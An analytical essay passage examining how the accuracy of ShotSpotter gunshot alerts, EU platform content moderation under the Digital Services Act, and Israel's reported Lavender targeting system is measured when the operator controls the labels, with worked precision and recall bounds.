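An evaluation in Durham, North Carolina, helps to separate false alerts from real gunfire that left no trace. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) counted 1,447 gunshot notifications in the area of a 12-month pilot, of which police confirmed 282. Its percentages imply that police confirmed about 9% of the notifications that came only from ShotSpotter, 28% of those that came only from 911 calls, and 44% of those that came from both. The low rate for 911 calls is consistent with gunfire often leaving no trace. The much lower rate for ShotSpotter alone may mean that some of its alerts were false, though people may also be more likely to call about shootings that leave a victim or other evidence.

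### Listening to the recordings

SoundThinking maintains that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. Using the alert to confirm itself would be incorporation bias, but someone else can check the recording by listening to it. The company sent the comptroller recordings of alerts that police had not confirmed, and said that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots. Because the company chose the examples, they show only that some unconfirmed alerts are probably real.

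San José, California, had its police staff listen to every alert. Northeastern University's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling* identifies the city's system as a product of Flock Safety, a different company, so the results don't apply to ShotSpotter, although the method would. The City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024) covers 270 alerts in 2023, before and after a recalibration in July.

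| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot | 67 | 115 |
| Not a gunshot | 42 | 9 |
| Staff could not tell | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 129 | 141 |

Only ten of the 182 alerts that staff judged to be gunshots had also reached the police in some other way, such as a 911 call. That supports the claim that these systems find gunfire nobody reports. But the labels came from police staff who knew, before they listened, that the system had classed each sound as a gunshot. Maher's remark about convincing yourself applies to them as much as to a company's reviewers. The city also could not calculate how many shots the system missed, though it noted that the system had failed to detect one fired directly beneath a sensor.

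### A floor and a ceiling

Precision cannot be calculated exactly when some alerts are unresolved, but it can be bounded. If the police confirm k of n alerts and rule out u, precision is between k/n, if every unresolved alert was false, and (n − u)/n, if every one was real.

| Alerts | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All ShotSpotter customers, 2019–2021 | none recorded | 99.6% |
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 9% | none recorded |
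| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 95% |
| San José, before recalibration | 52% | 67% |
| San José, after recalibration | 82% | 94% |

Counting only confirmed shootings as correct alerts gives a lower bound on ShotSpotter's accuracy, and counting every alert not reported as an error gives an upper bound. The company publishes the upper bound, and its critics often quote the lower bound as if it were the accuracy rate. In New York the two are 82 percentage points apart, so the system could be excellent or very poor. San José narrowed the gap to about 12 points after its recalibration by having someone examine each case.

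Both limits depend on the labels being right. For example, New York's police could treat a 911 call as confirmation, even though the caller may have heard the same firework that set off the sensors. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 89 had a matching 911 call. If some of those had no other supporting evidence, the true floor is below 13%.

### What New York's contract rewarded

New York's police department had agreed to a performance standard that left false alerts out altogether. From March 2022 the company had to reach 90% in each borough on this measure:

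published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

If the company missed its target for a borough in two months of a quarter, the city received a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The company usually met the target, except in Manhattan, where it fell short in eight months of 2022. The auditors confirmed that the city had deducted credits for two quarters of that year.

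The formula resembles recall, except that its numerator includes every published alert instead of only the correct ones. In January 2022 the company published 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, for a score of 84%. If its reviewers had published 78 more alerts, all for fireworks, the score would have risen to 90%. Publishing an alert never lowers the score, so a reviewer who is unsure about a sound can lower it only by dismissing the sound.

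The count of missed shootings was incomplete too. The police could report a miss only if they learned of the shooting from a 911 call or a patrol, so a shot that neither the system nor anybody else reported did not count. Shootings with casualties are a better test because the police nearly always learn of them. In Durham, ShotSpotter published alerts for 26 of 52 known incidents in which somebody was wounded or killed, while 911 callers reported 50. SoundThinking objects that the evaluation included indoor shootings, although its sensors are designed only for outdoor gunfire. If so, 26 out of 52 understates how well the system detects outdoor shootings.

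SoundThinking denies that it escapes liability for false alerts. It says its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy under a formula that counts both false alerts and missed shootings, and that this gives customers a financial reason to report errors. New York's contract used a different formula. Even the formula the company describes relies on the police to identify false alerts. If half of all alerts were wrong and the system missed no shootings, the company would still meet the target as long as customers reported no more than a fifth of the wrong alerts.

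### What live-fire tests could add

In a live-fire test, police fire guns at known places and times, so the labels don't depend on what officers find afterwards. *Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 1999) reports an early trial in Redwood City, California, that measured how well the system detected and located different weapons. The company also runs live-fire tests to check whether it has installed enough sensors, according to Calhoun's *ShotSpotter Sample Live Fire Test Data*, which includes recordings from a December 2018 test in Pittsburgh.

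Test firings of guns measure recall and location error, but not how often the system sends false alerts. To measure that, testers would also have to set off fireworks and make other loud noises, without telling the reviewers that a test was under way. To calculate precision, they would also need to know how common each kind of noise is. Suppose a test found that the system sent alerts for 90% of gunshots and 2% of other bangs. In a district with 100 gunshots and 1,000 other bangs a year, it would send 90 correct alerts and 20 false ones, a precision of 82%. With 10,000 other bangs, it would send 200 false alerts, and precision would fall to 31%.

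A city could combine the two approaches by having outside listeners label a random sample of real alerts mixed with test recordings whose source is known. The listeners' mistakes on the test recordings would show how far to trust their labels for the real alerts.

### Decisions since 2025

Cities have kept buying gunshot detection without this evidence. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) found that the system greatly increased gunshot notifications in that North Carolina city. However, the evaluators lacked data on which incidents the police had confirmed, which they called a notable limitation, and they made no recommendation on whether to keep the system. In June 2026, Detroit's council renewed its ShotSpotter contract by five votes to four, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter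 gunshot detection contract* (2026).

Chicago has been without ShotSpotter for two years. In May 2026 Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a map of crime since the shutdown. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* criticizes the map for having no peer review or documented method and for ignoring seasonal changes in crime. On November 18 the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

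Two weeks later Phoenix agreed to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival system. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reports that police cited faster response times and lower crime in the areas with sensors. A commander acknowledged, however, that too many other factors were involved to credit FireFLY with the fall in crime. Neither response times nor crime rates measure how many of the alerts were gunfire.

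## Content moderation judged by the platform's own rules and reviewers

A social media company decides which posts are forbidden, while SoundThinking has no such control over what a gunshot is. The company also trains the classifiers that enforce its rules, hires the people who check the classifiers, hears the first appeal and publishes the accuracy figures. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is and lets users take disputes to outside bodies. Outsiders can therefore compare the platforms' accuracy figures with a second opinion, but only for disputed cases.

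### Where the labels come from

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook trains and checks its AI classifiers. Reviewers look at posts that users or software have flagged and label each violating post with the rule it breaks. Meta uses these labels to train the classifiers and to add to the lists of known violations that other software searches for. Before launching a new classifier, Meta runs it without letting it remove anything, and reviewers judge whether its decisions would have been right. After the launch, Meta monitors how often users appeal and how often they win. It also audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers.

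Reviewers who work for Meta or its contractors supply the labels at each of these stages. If most of them misread a slur in Slovak, the classifier will learn their mistake, and the tests before and after launch will probably score the same mistake as correct.

Software makes most of the decisions. Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. According to Drecksler (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. By then, TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, 41% fewer than in October 2024.

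### Wrong decisions and bad rules

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms, describes in its *Transparency Report* a Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook removed. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require, so the removal was a mistake under those rules. Meta restored the photo after the Centre ruled against the company. Someone who thinks Facebook should allow uncensored nudes disagrees with the rule itself, and no accuracy figure can settle that disagreement.

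Many rules leave room for judgement, and platforms have used this as a reason not to publish accuracy figures. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, points out that the company was already using these measures internally. Ambiguity does make accuracy harder to measure, but a company can address this by reporting how often its reviewers disagree.

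### Counting removals and judging them

Davy, a former data scientist on a trust and safety team, says that software can count removals, appeals and restored posts, but somebody has to judge individual posts to measure precision, recall and *prevalence* (the share of content, or of what people view, that breaks the rules).

Davy's example is Meta's rule on adult nudity. In one quarter of late 2024, Meta took action against 66.6 million pieces of content under this rule, roughly double the previous quarter's number. Users might have posted more nudity, Meta might have become better at finding it, or its software might have started removing innocent pictures. Davy concludes that wrongful removals had increased at least somewhat, because the number of successful appeals more than doubled. The total number of appeals stayed level, which by itself would seem to count against that explanation.

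That is a reasonable conclusion about the number of mistakes, but it does not show that a larger share of removals was wrong. If removals and successful appeals both double, the share of removals that Meta reverses stays the same. Appeals also do not show how large the wrong share was. Suppose that 400,000 of the 66 million removals ended in a successful appeal, and that Meta restores every wrongly removed post that is appealed. If one in ten wronged users appeals, Meta made 4 million mistakes and its precision was 94%. If one in fifty appeals, it made 20 million and its precision was 70%.

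Meta published its first direct estimate of precision a year later. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts "enforcement precision", the share of all removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. In the first announcement, Meta did not say how many removals it had checked or who had checked them.

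Meta also presented the result as less than one mistake per 1,000 pieces of content produced. This figure and the earlier one, which means that about one removal in ten is wrong, can both be correct because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. The earlier figure is more useful to someone whose post has been removed. Even one mistake per 1,000 would mean 200 million mistakes if people had produced 200 billion pieces of content that quarter.

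Meta's prevalence figures come from samples of content that Meta labels, so changes in labelling can change the figures. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how the samples were labelled. If the true amount of nudity stayed the same and the new labels are more accurate, the old ones missed about a third of it.

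Meta announced in the same report that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In the next report, Meta put the prevalence of nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, down from 0.10–0.11%, and credited large language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Meta may well be right, but if similar models both remove posts and label the samples, they could miss the same posts in both jobs, and prevalence would seem lower than it is.

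### The Act's accuracy requirement

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official EU language. The article does not define accuracy or require anyone outside the company to check the labels, and Davy calls the information published under it essentially meaningless.

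At first, each platform chose its own measure. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) uses the outcomes of user appeals to measure the company's automated moderation. Meta used an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. For the first half of 2025, this was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. The rate for every language was higher than the combined figure, probably because the latter also covers other actions, such as account removals. Facebook automatically closed more than 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months.

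The overturn rate counts a removal as correct unless Meta reverses it, much as Michigan counted a fraud finding as correct unless somebody appealed. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", but still considers the rate a rough guide to accuracy.

A common template then replaced these separate measures. The first harmonised reports, due in February 2026, cover the second half of 2025 and include accuracy, precision and recall. *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (European Commission, 2026) presents the template as a way to compare platforms and check their reports against a public database of individual moderation decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the eight largest social media platforms.

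The last column of this table is not in the reports, but algebra can recover it. Let *A* be accuracy, *v* precision and *r* recall, and let *s* be the share of the checked cases that break the rules. Missed violations make up s(1 − r) of all cases, and wrong removals make up sr(1 − v)/v. Together they are all the errors, 1 − A, so

s = (1 − A) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − v)/v]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of checked cases that break the rules |
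|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The implied shares are approximate because of rounding, and they hold only if each platform calculated all three figures from the same cases. Snapchat cannot have done so, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89% on a single set of cases, and it reported a lower figure. It may have averaged results from different sets.

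The other platforms seem to have tested their software on very different material. Where only about 1% of cases break the rules, a program that removed nothing would be about 99% accurate. YouTube's software has almost exactly that accuracy, even though its reported recall means that it catches only about one violation in 670. (For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.)

On TikTok, by contrast, nearly all the checked cases were violations. According to Social Media Today, TikTok also reported that its automated systems had handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same figure as its recall. The match suggests that TikTok calculated recall by dividing the violations its software removed by all the violations that its software or staff found. Rule-breaking videos that nobody found would then be missing from the calculation, like the undetected frauds in a welfare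 agency's files.

Ranking the platforms by recall could be unfair to Facebook. Its recall was 52%, compared with TikTok's 93.8%, but Facebook may have searched for violations among ordinary posts, which is a much harder test.

The figures are also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and its harmonised report for the next six months gives 91.8%. The later report covers more kinds of content and may use a different formula, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok's software got worse. Meta's harmonised reports give a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, while its first estimate of enforcement precision, for part of the same period, was only "more than" 90% and 87%. The gap could exist because the harmonised figures cover automated moderation in the EU while the earlier estimate covers all removals worldwide,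 or because Meta used different methods to find the errors.

Trujillo and colleagues found problems even with figures that require no judgement. YouTube reported that it had removed 29.95 million pieces of user content on its own initiative because they broke its terms, but it submitted only 0.17 million such decisions to the public database. Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X gave them for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave theirs by country instead.

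### Appeals to the company

Before the common template, Meta published detailed appeal figures for Facebook, covering ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025. The percentages are approximate because some appeals concern content removed before that period.

| Rule | Removals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of removals restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
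| Adult nudity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Meta restored 2.5% of removals under its hateful conduct rule and the same share under its cybersecurity rule. Few users appealed the cybersecurity removals, but Meta reversed 94% of those they did appeal, eight times the rate for hateful conduct. A critic could cite that 94%, while Meta could cite the 97.5% of cybersecurity removals that stood, and both would be accurate. Neither figure gives the error rate, because nobody re-examined the removals that users did not appeal.

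People can also complain when Meta leaves up a post they have reported. Meta received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary content on Facebook and removed the content in about 10% of cases.

These figures also depend on how easy it is to appeal. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the Act. If users struggle to appeal, Meta will discover fewer of its mistakes and report a lower overturn rate.

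A large number of reversals is just as hard to interpret. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports a Commission finding that platforms had overturned nearly 50 million moderation decisions thanks to the Digital Services Act. The Commission cited this number to answer accusations that the Act is a tool of censorship. The figure is good evidence that appeals correct many mistakes, but it does not show what share of moderation decisions is wrong.

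### Appeals Centre Europe

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows users to take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It judges whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions and human rights standards that the platform applies. The platform therefore still defines what counts as a violation, even though outsiders label the cases.

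Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided 10,285. It could review the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59%).

| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
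| Platform suspended an account | under 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre made a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging whether the platform was right. Most of these cases were account suspensions. The Centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension, but platforms sometimes say they cannot find it, or send only the user's profile text. For content that is still online, the Centre can often follow a link instead.

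Default decisions are unresolved cases, like the ShotSpotter alerts after which police found no evidence either way. The Centre would have disagreed with 17% of the decisions it considered if the platforms had been right in all of these cases, and with 88% if they had been wrong in all of them. The 59% figure requires no assumption about the default decisions, but it covers only cases with available content, and platforms may find it easier to supply content in some kinds of dispute than in others.

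Published reversal rates differ partly because of how they count cases settled without a substantive review or a formal decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. In cases where it needed to see restricted content, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 72.1% of cases that received a substantive legal review. TikTok (2025) reported that dispute bodies closed 59 cases about its decisions in the second half of 2024. They disagreed with TikTok in 17, agreed in 13 and resolved 29 without a formal decision. The reversal rate is 57% if the cases without a formal decision are excluded and 29% if they are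 included.

### Who chooses to dispute a decision

Even if the Centre had seen the content in every case, its reversal rate would not be an error rate, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Someone who knows they broke the rules has less reason to dispute a decision than someone who believes they did nothing wrong.

Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, and suppose that users are *k* times as likely to dispute a wrong removal as a correct one. Then the share of disputed removals that are wrong is

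ke / (ke + 1 − e)

The Centre disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed. The share of all removals that are wrong depends on k, which is how many times as likely users are to dispute a wrong removal as a right one. If k is 1, 52% of all removals are wrong. If k is 10, about 10% are wrong, and if k is 50, about 2% are. Meta's claim that 91% of Facebook's removals are correct and the Centre's finding that 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed were mistakes would both be true if k were about 12 and Meta and the Centre agreed about which removals were wrong. Nobody has measured k, and it probably varies with the rule, the language and how much the user depends on the account.

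The reversal rate can also understate the error rate if users are less likely to dispute wrongful removals than correct ones. For example, a user who values a post may dispute its removal even when it clearly broke the rules, while thousands of people who lost a trivial comment by mistake do nothing.

Disputes about content that platforms left up are even less typical. Three organisations that campaign against hatred or monitor harmful content brought more than 1,000 of the cases the Centre reviewed in this category, nearly half the total. The Centre sided with them in 68% of their cases, and with one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, in 84%. These organisations look for posts they think platforms have wrongly left up, and some use the results to argue for changes. Another organisation submitted hundreds of racist Instagram posts from around one Champions League football match, and the Centre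 ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed. This is strong evidence that platforms miss obvious violations even after somebody reports them. But one can infer almost nothing from it about the millions of reported posts that nobody took to the Centre, or the far greater number that nobody reported.

### What a random sample would add

A random sample would remove the effect of users' choices about whether to appeal. Suppose outsiders drew 1,000 of Facebook's removals at random, labelled each one under Facebook's rules and found 90 mistakes. The estimated error rate would be 9%, plus or minus about 1.8 percentage points. Drawing separate samples for each language and rule would show whether, for example, moderation is worse in Maltese than in Slovenian or Maltese speakers are more likely to appeal.

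Estimating recall is harder because violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain only about ten violations. Evaluators would need to draw a much larger sample, or include more of the posts the classifier scored as likely violations and weight the results to correct for this.

Platforms can already draw such samples because they can see everything on their services, and Meta audits random samples of its decisions. The public lacks an outside opinion on the same posts. If Meta gave the Centre 1,000 of the removals it had already checked, with its own verdicts hidden, both would be labelling the same cases under the same rules. Any difference between their error rates would come from their judgements rather than from which users complained.

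### The Centre's funding and the platforms' replies

The Centre started with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which Meta created and funded to support the Oversight Board, a body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. This could make the Centre reluctant to criticise Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but the Centre's results show no consistent favouritism. When platforms had removed content, the Centre disagreed with Facebook in 55% of cases, TikTok in 49% and Instagram in 47%. When they had left content up, it disagreed most often with Instagram (71%). The comparison is weak evidence, because users brought different kinds of cases against each company.

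The Centre's continuing income could create the opposite incentive. Platforms pay for the procedure and users choose which body to approach, so a dispute body that often sides with users may attract more cases and more fees. Neither possibility shows that the Centre's labels are wrong. Other reviewers could test them by labelling some of the same cases without knowing the Centre's decisions.

The Centre's decisions are not binding. After more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three organisations, the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond. User Rights found that its recommendations matched TikTok's final handling of nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

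Some of the platforms' objections concern the scope of the law. According to the Centre, they sometimes argue that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeated violations, and YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the Act. The Centre disagrees with the first argument and is concerned about the second. A platform can also legitimately disagree about the content itself, since its staff may know the account's history or how the company has interpreted an unclear rule. But when a platform rejects a decision without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the Centre misunderstood the rule or the platform is refusing to admit a mistake.

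### What Article 37 audits check

Under Article 37, every very large platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the Act's most significant innovations, because critics have long complained that nobody can verify what platforms disclose and that their transparency reports are mainly public relations.

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) test whether a company has met its obligations under the Act. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), for example, begins with management's own report on YouTube's compliance, which includes management's conclusions about individual provisions. The accountants' assurance report follows. Companies then publish a response to the auditors' recommendations, as Google did in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

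This kind of audit can catch missing languages, faulty arithmetic, or a description that doesn't match how the company calculated a figure. These checks are useful given the errors that Trujillo and colleagues found. But Article 15(1)(e) requires only that a platform publish indicators of accuracy. A company could comply by correctly calculating an overturn rate from its own appeal decisions, and an auditor could approve the figure without looking at any removed posts.

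The audit firm KPMG (2026) compared published audits and found that results were steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. A better result means that a platform complies with more of its obligations, but it may still remove just as many posts by mistake. Davy notes that the first audits barely addressed how to measure whether moderation works.

Davy sees another possible route in Article 40, which lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, perhaps including the platforms' own accuracy measures. That process has only recently begun. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, such as the number of likes and comments on a post.

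## Military target classifiers checked by the army that uses them

Unlike a Facebook user whose post is removed, someone whom an army marks as a militant cannot appeal to an outside body and usually never learns of the mark. The army decides who counts as a militant, tests its own software and records whom it has killed, mostly in secret. Outsiders have to judge the software from leaks, official statements and the work of casualty recorders (organisations that document deaths in war).

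Enough evidence exists to examine two systems, Lavender and Project Maven. Lavender is a program that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, picked out suspected militants in Gaza. Project Maven is an American military programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage and other data.

### What officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to find targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023. The Guardian also published their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify such claims without access to the army's systems.

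According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on people the army already considered militants, then searched for others who resembled them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, describes a similar system without naming it. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often could raise a person's score.

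Human Rights Watch studied a 2023 presentation by the unit's head of data science and believes it describes Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool in the presentation used "positive unlabeled learning", a method for data in which some people are labeled positive and the rest are unlabeled. The army cannot calculate a false positive rate from such data, because it has not confirmed that anyone in the data is a civilian.

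Someone has to choose the score above which a person becomes a target. One senior officer, B., said that on days when the army ran out of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Four of the six officers said the list held 37,000 people at its peak. B. said the total also depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The army could therefore lengthen the list by lowering the cutoff, which added people who looked less like the known militants, or by changing who counted as a militant.

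The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army let them treat Lavender's output on junior militants almost as an order. Before approving a strike, they checked that the target was a man and looked at the expected harm to civilians. The first check took B. about 20 seconds. B. defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant.

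The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify every target. The first denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an officer described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. But he also said that people make the final decisions, and because he spoke before the war, his talk is not evidence of how carefully anyone checked targets during it.

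The officers' accounts also do not fully agree. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that approval to rely on Lavender came at about the end of that period. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked because of their scores.

### Who checked the 90%

The officers said that before the approval, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and concluded that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time.

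This is a better design than Michigan's or SoundThinking's, because a case did not count as correct merely because nobody had complained. Sampling error was also small, about 3 percentage points either way if the staff checked 400 people. The weakness is in the labels. According to Ynetnews's summary of the Guardian's report, the intelligence unit did the sampling itself, so the unit that built Lavender also decided when it was right. +972's account does not describe the evidence the staff used. If they looked at the same phone records and contacts that had produced the score, their check would have suffered from incorporation bias.

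The meaning of "right" is also uncertain. The officers sometimes spoke of affiliation with Hamas and sometimes of membership in its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants, so many people were affiliated with it without being fighters. One officer asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left.

If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. The number of errors would be larger under a stricter definition. Suppose that the list contained the following people (the split is invented):

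| People on the list | Number | Error if the label is "affiliated with Hamas"? | Error if the label is "member of the military wing"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the military wing | 25,900 | no | no |
| Police, civil defence workers and other civilian staff | 7,400 | no | yes |
| People with no link to Hamas | 3,700 | yes | yes |
| **Recorded error rate** | | **10%** | **30%** |

Under the looser definition, the record shows 7,400 fewer errors, although the same people remain on the list. In the formula for recorded precision, true precision is 70%, and the records count two-thirds of the wrong flags as right.

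The IDF states that a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group or are directly participating in hostilities, so affiliation is not the legal test. Some police officers might meet the second condition, but a job with the police does not establish that they do. Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, whereas a score compiled from surveillance data creates a presumption about people who have done nothing threatening.

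A strike on a correctly labeled target can still be unlawful, because the attacker must also weigh the harm to other people. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually and does not carry out a strike if the expected harm would be excessive.

### Civil defence workers in the training data

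A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He objected that training the model on these workers' communications made it more likely to select civilians when the army applied it to the whole population. A rescue worker's calls may resemble those of a nurse or an electrician more than those of a fighter, so the model can also select people who have never worked for Hamas.

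A test that used the same loose definition would miss part of the damage, because it would count a civil defence worker as a correct selection. It would record a mistake only when the person selected fell outside even that broad category.

The 90% also applies only to the cutoff in force when the staff drew their sample. If the army first selected 20,000 people with 90% precision, and then lowered the cutoff to add 17,000 people of whom 60% were militants, precision for the full list would fall to about 76%, with 8,800 errors instead of 3,700. The army would need a new sample to discover this.

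Some mistakes arose after Lavender had scored a person. B. said most of its errors happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home. Checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas would not reveal who was carrying his phone. If the name was right 90% of the time, and a correctly identified man still had his phone 90% of the time, the army would be following the right person in 81% of cases.

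### Why correction is rare

Michigan's unemployment agency reopened old cases and heard from some of the people it had accused. An army cannot hear from someone it has killed, and it may also have destroyed the documents and phones that could have shown whether its accusation was correct.

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after each assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. In the full +972 article, which Green Social Thought reprinted, the officers said that the army stopped doing this for junior militants marked by AI, to save time. They often did not know whether the target was dead. Three of them described a strike on a family home when the target turned out not to be there. Without such checks, the army collects no new labels that could correct the 90%.

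The attacker also decides how to classify the dead. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* quotes an intelligence source who accompanied troops: "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people whom it recorded as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. Being unarmed does not prove that somebody was a civilian, but it is a reason to look for better evidence than the battalion's own classification.

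The army's own intelligence directorate used a stricter method. It kept a database of 47,653 people it considered active militants, and it attached a specific piece of intelligence to the name of each one it was sure the army had killed. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead, including 7,330 it was certain about. Public statements had put the number of dead militants as high as 20,000. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so the share who were civilians would be 83% if 8,900 were militants and 62% if 20,000 were.

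The 83% figure also has errors. The database leaves out militants whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without being members. The ministry's count probably leaves out many deaths too. The army at first did not dispute the figures, then told the Guardian three weeks later that they were incorrect. The figures also cover the whole war, so they do not measure Lavender's accuracy.

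Intelligence sources said that the list of 47,653 names was based on the armed groups' internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. If the documents are genuine, the army could compare them with Lavender's 37,000 selections to get labels that do not come from Lavender's own data, but no such comparison is public.

The US military can be slow to change an official label. In April 2018 its Africa Command announced that an airstrike near El Buur in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). Amnesty International found no sign that the command had investigated on the ground. None of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about the attacks (The Intercept, 2019).

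### Project Maven in Somalia

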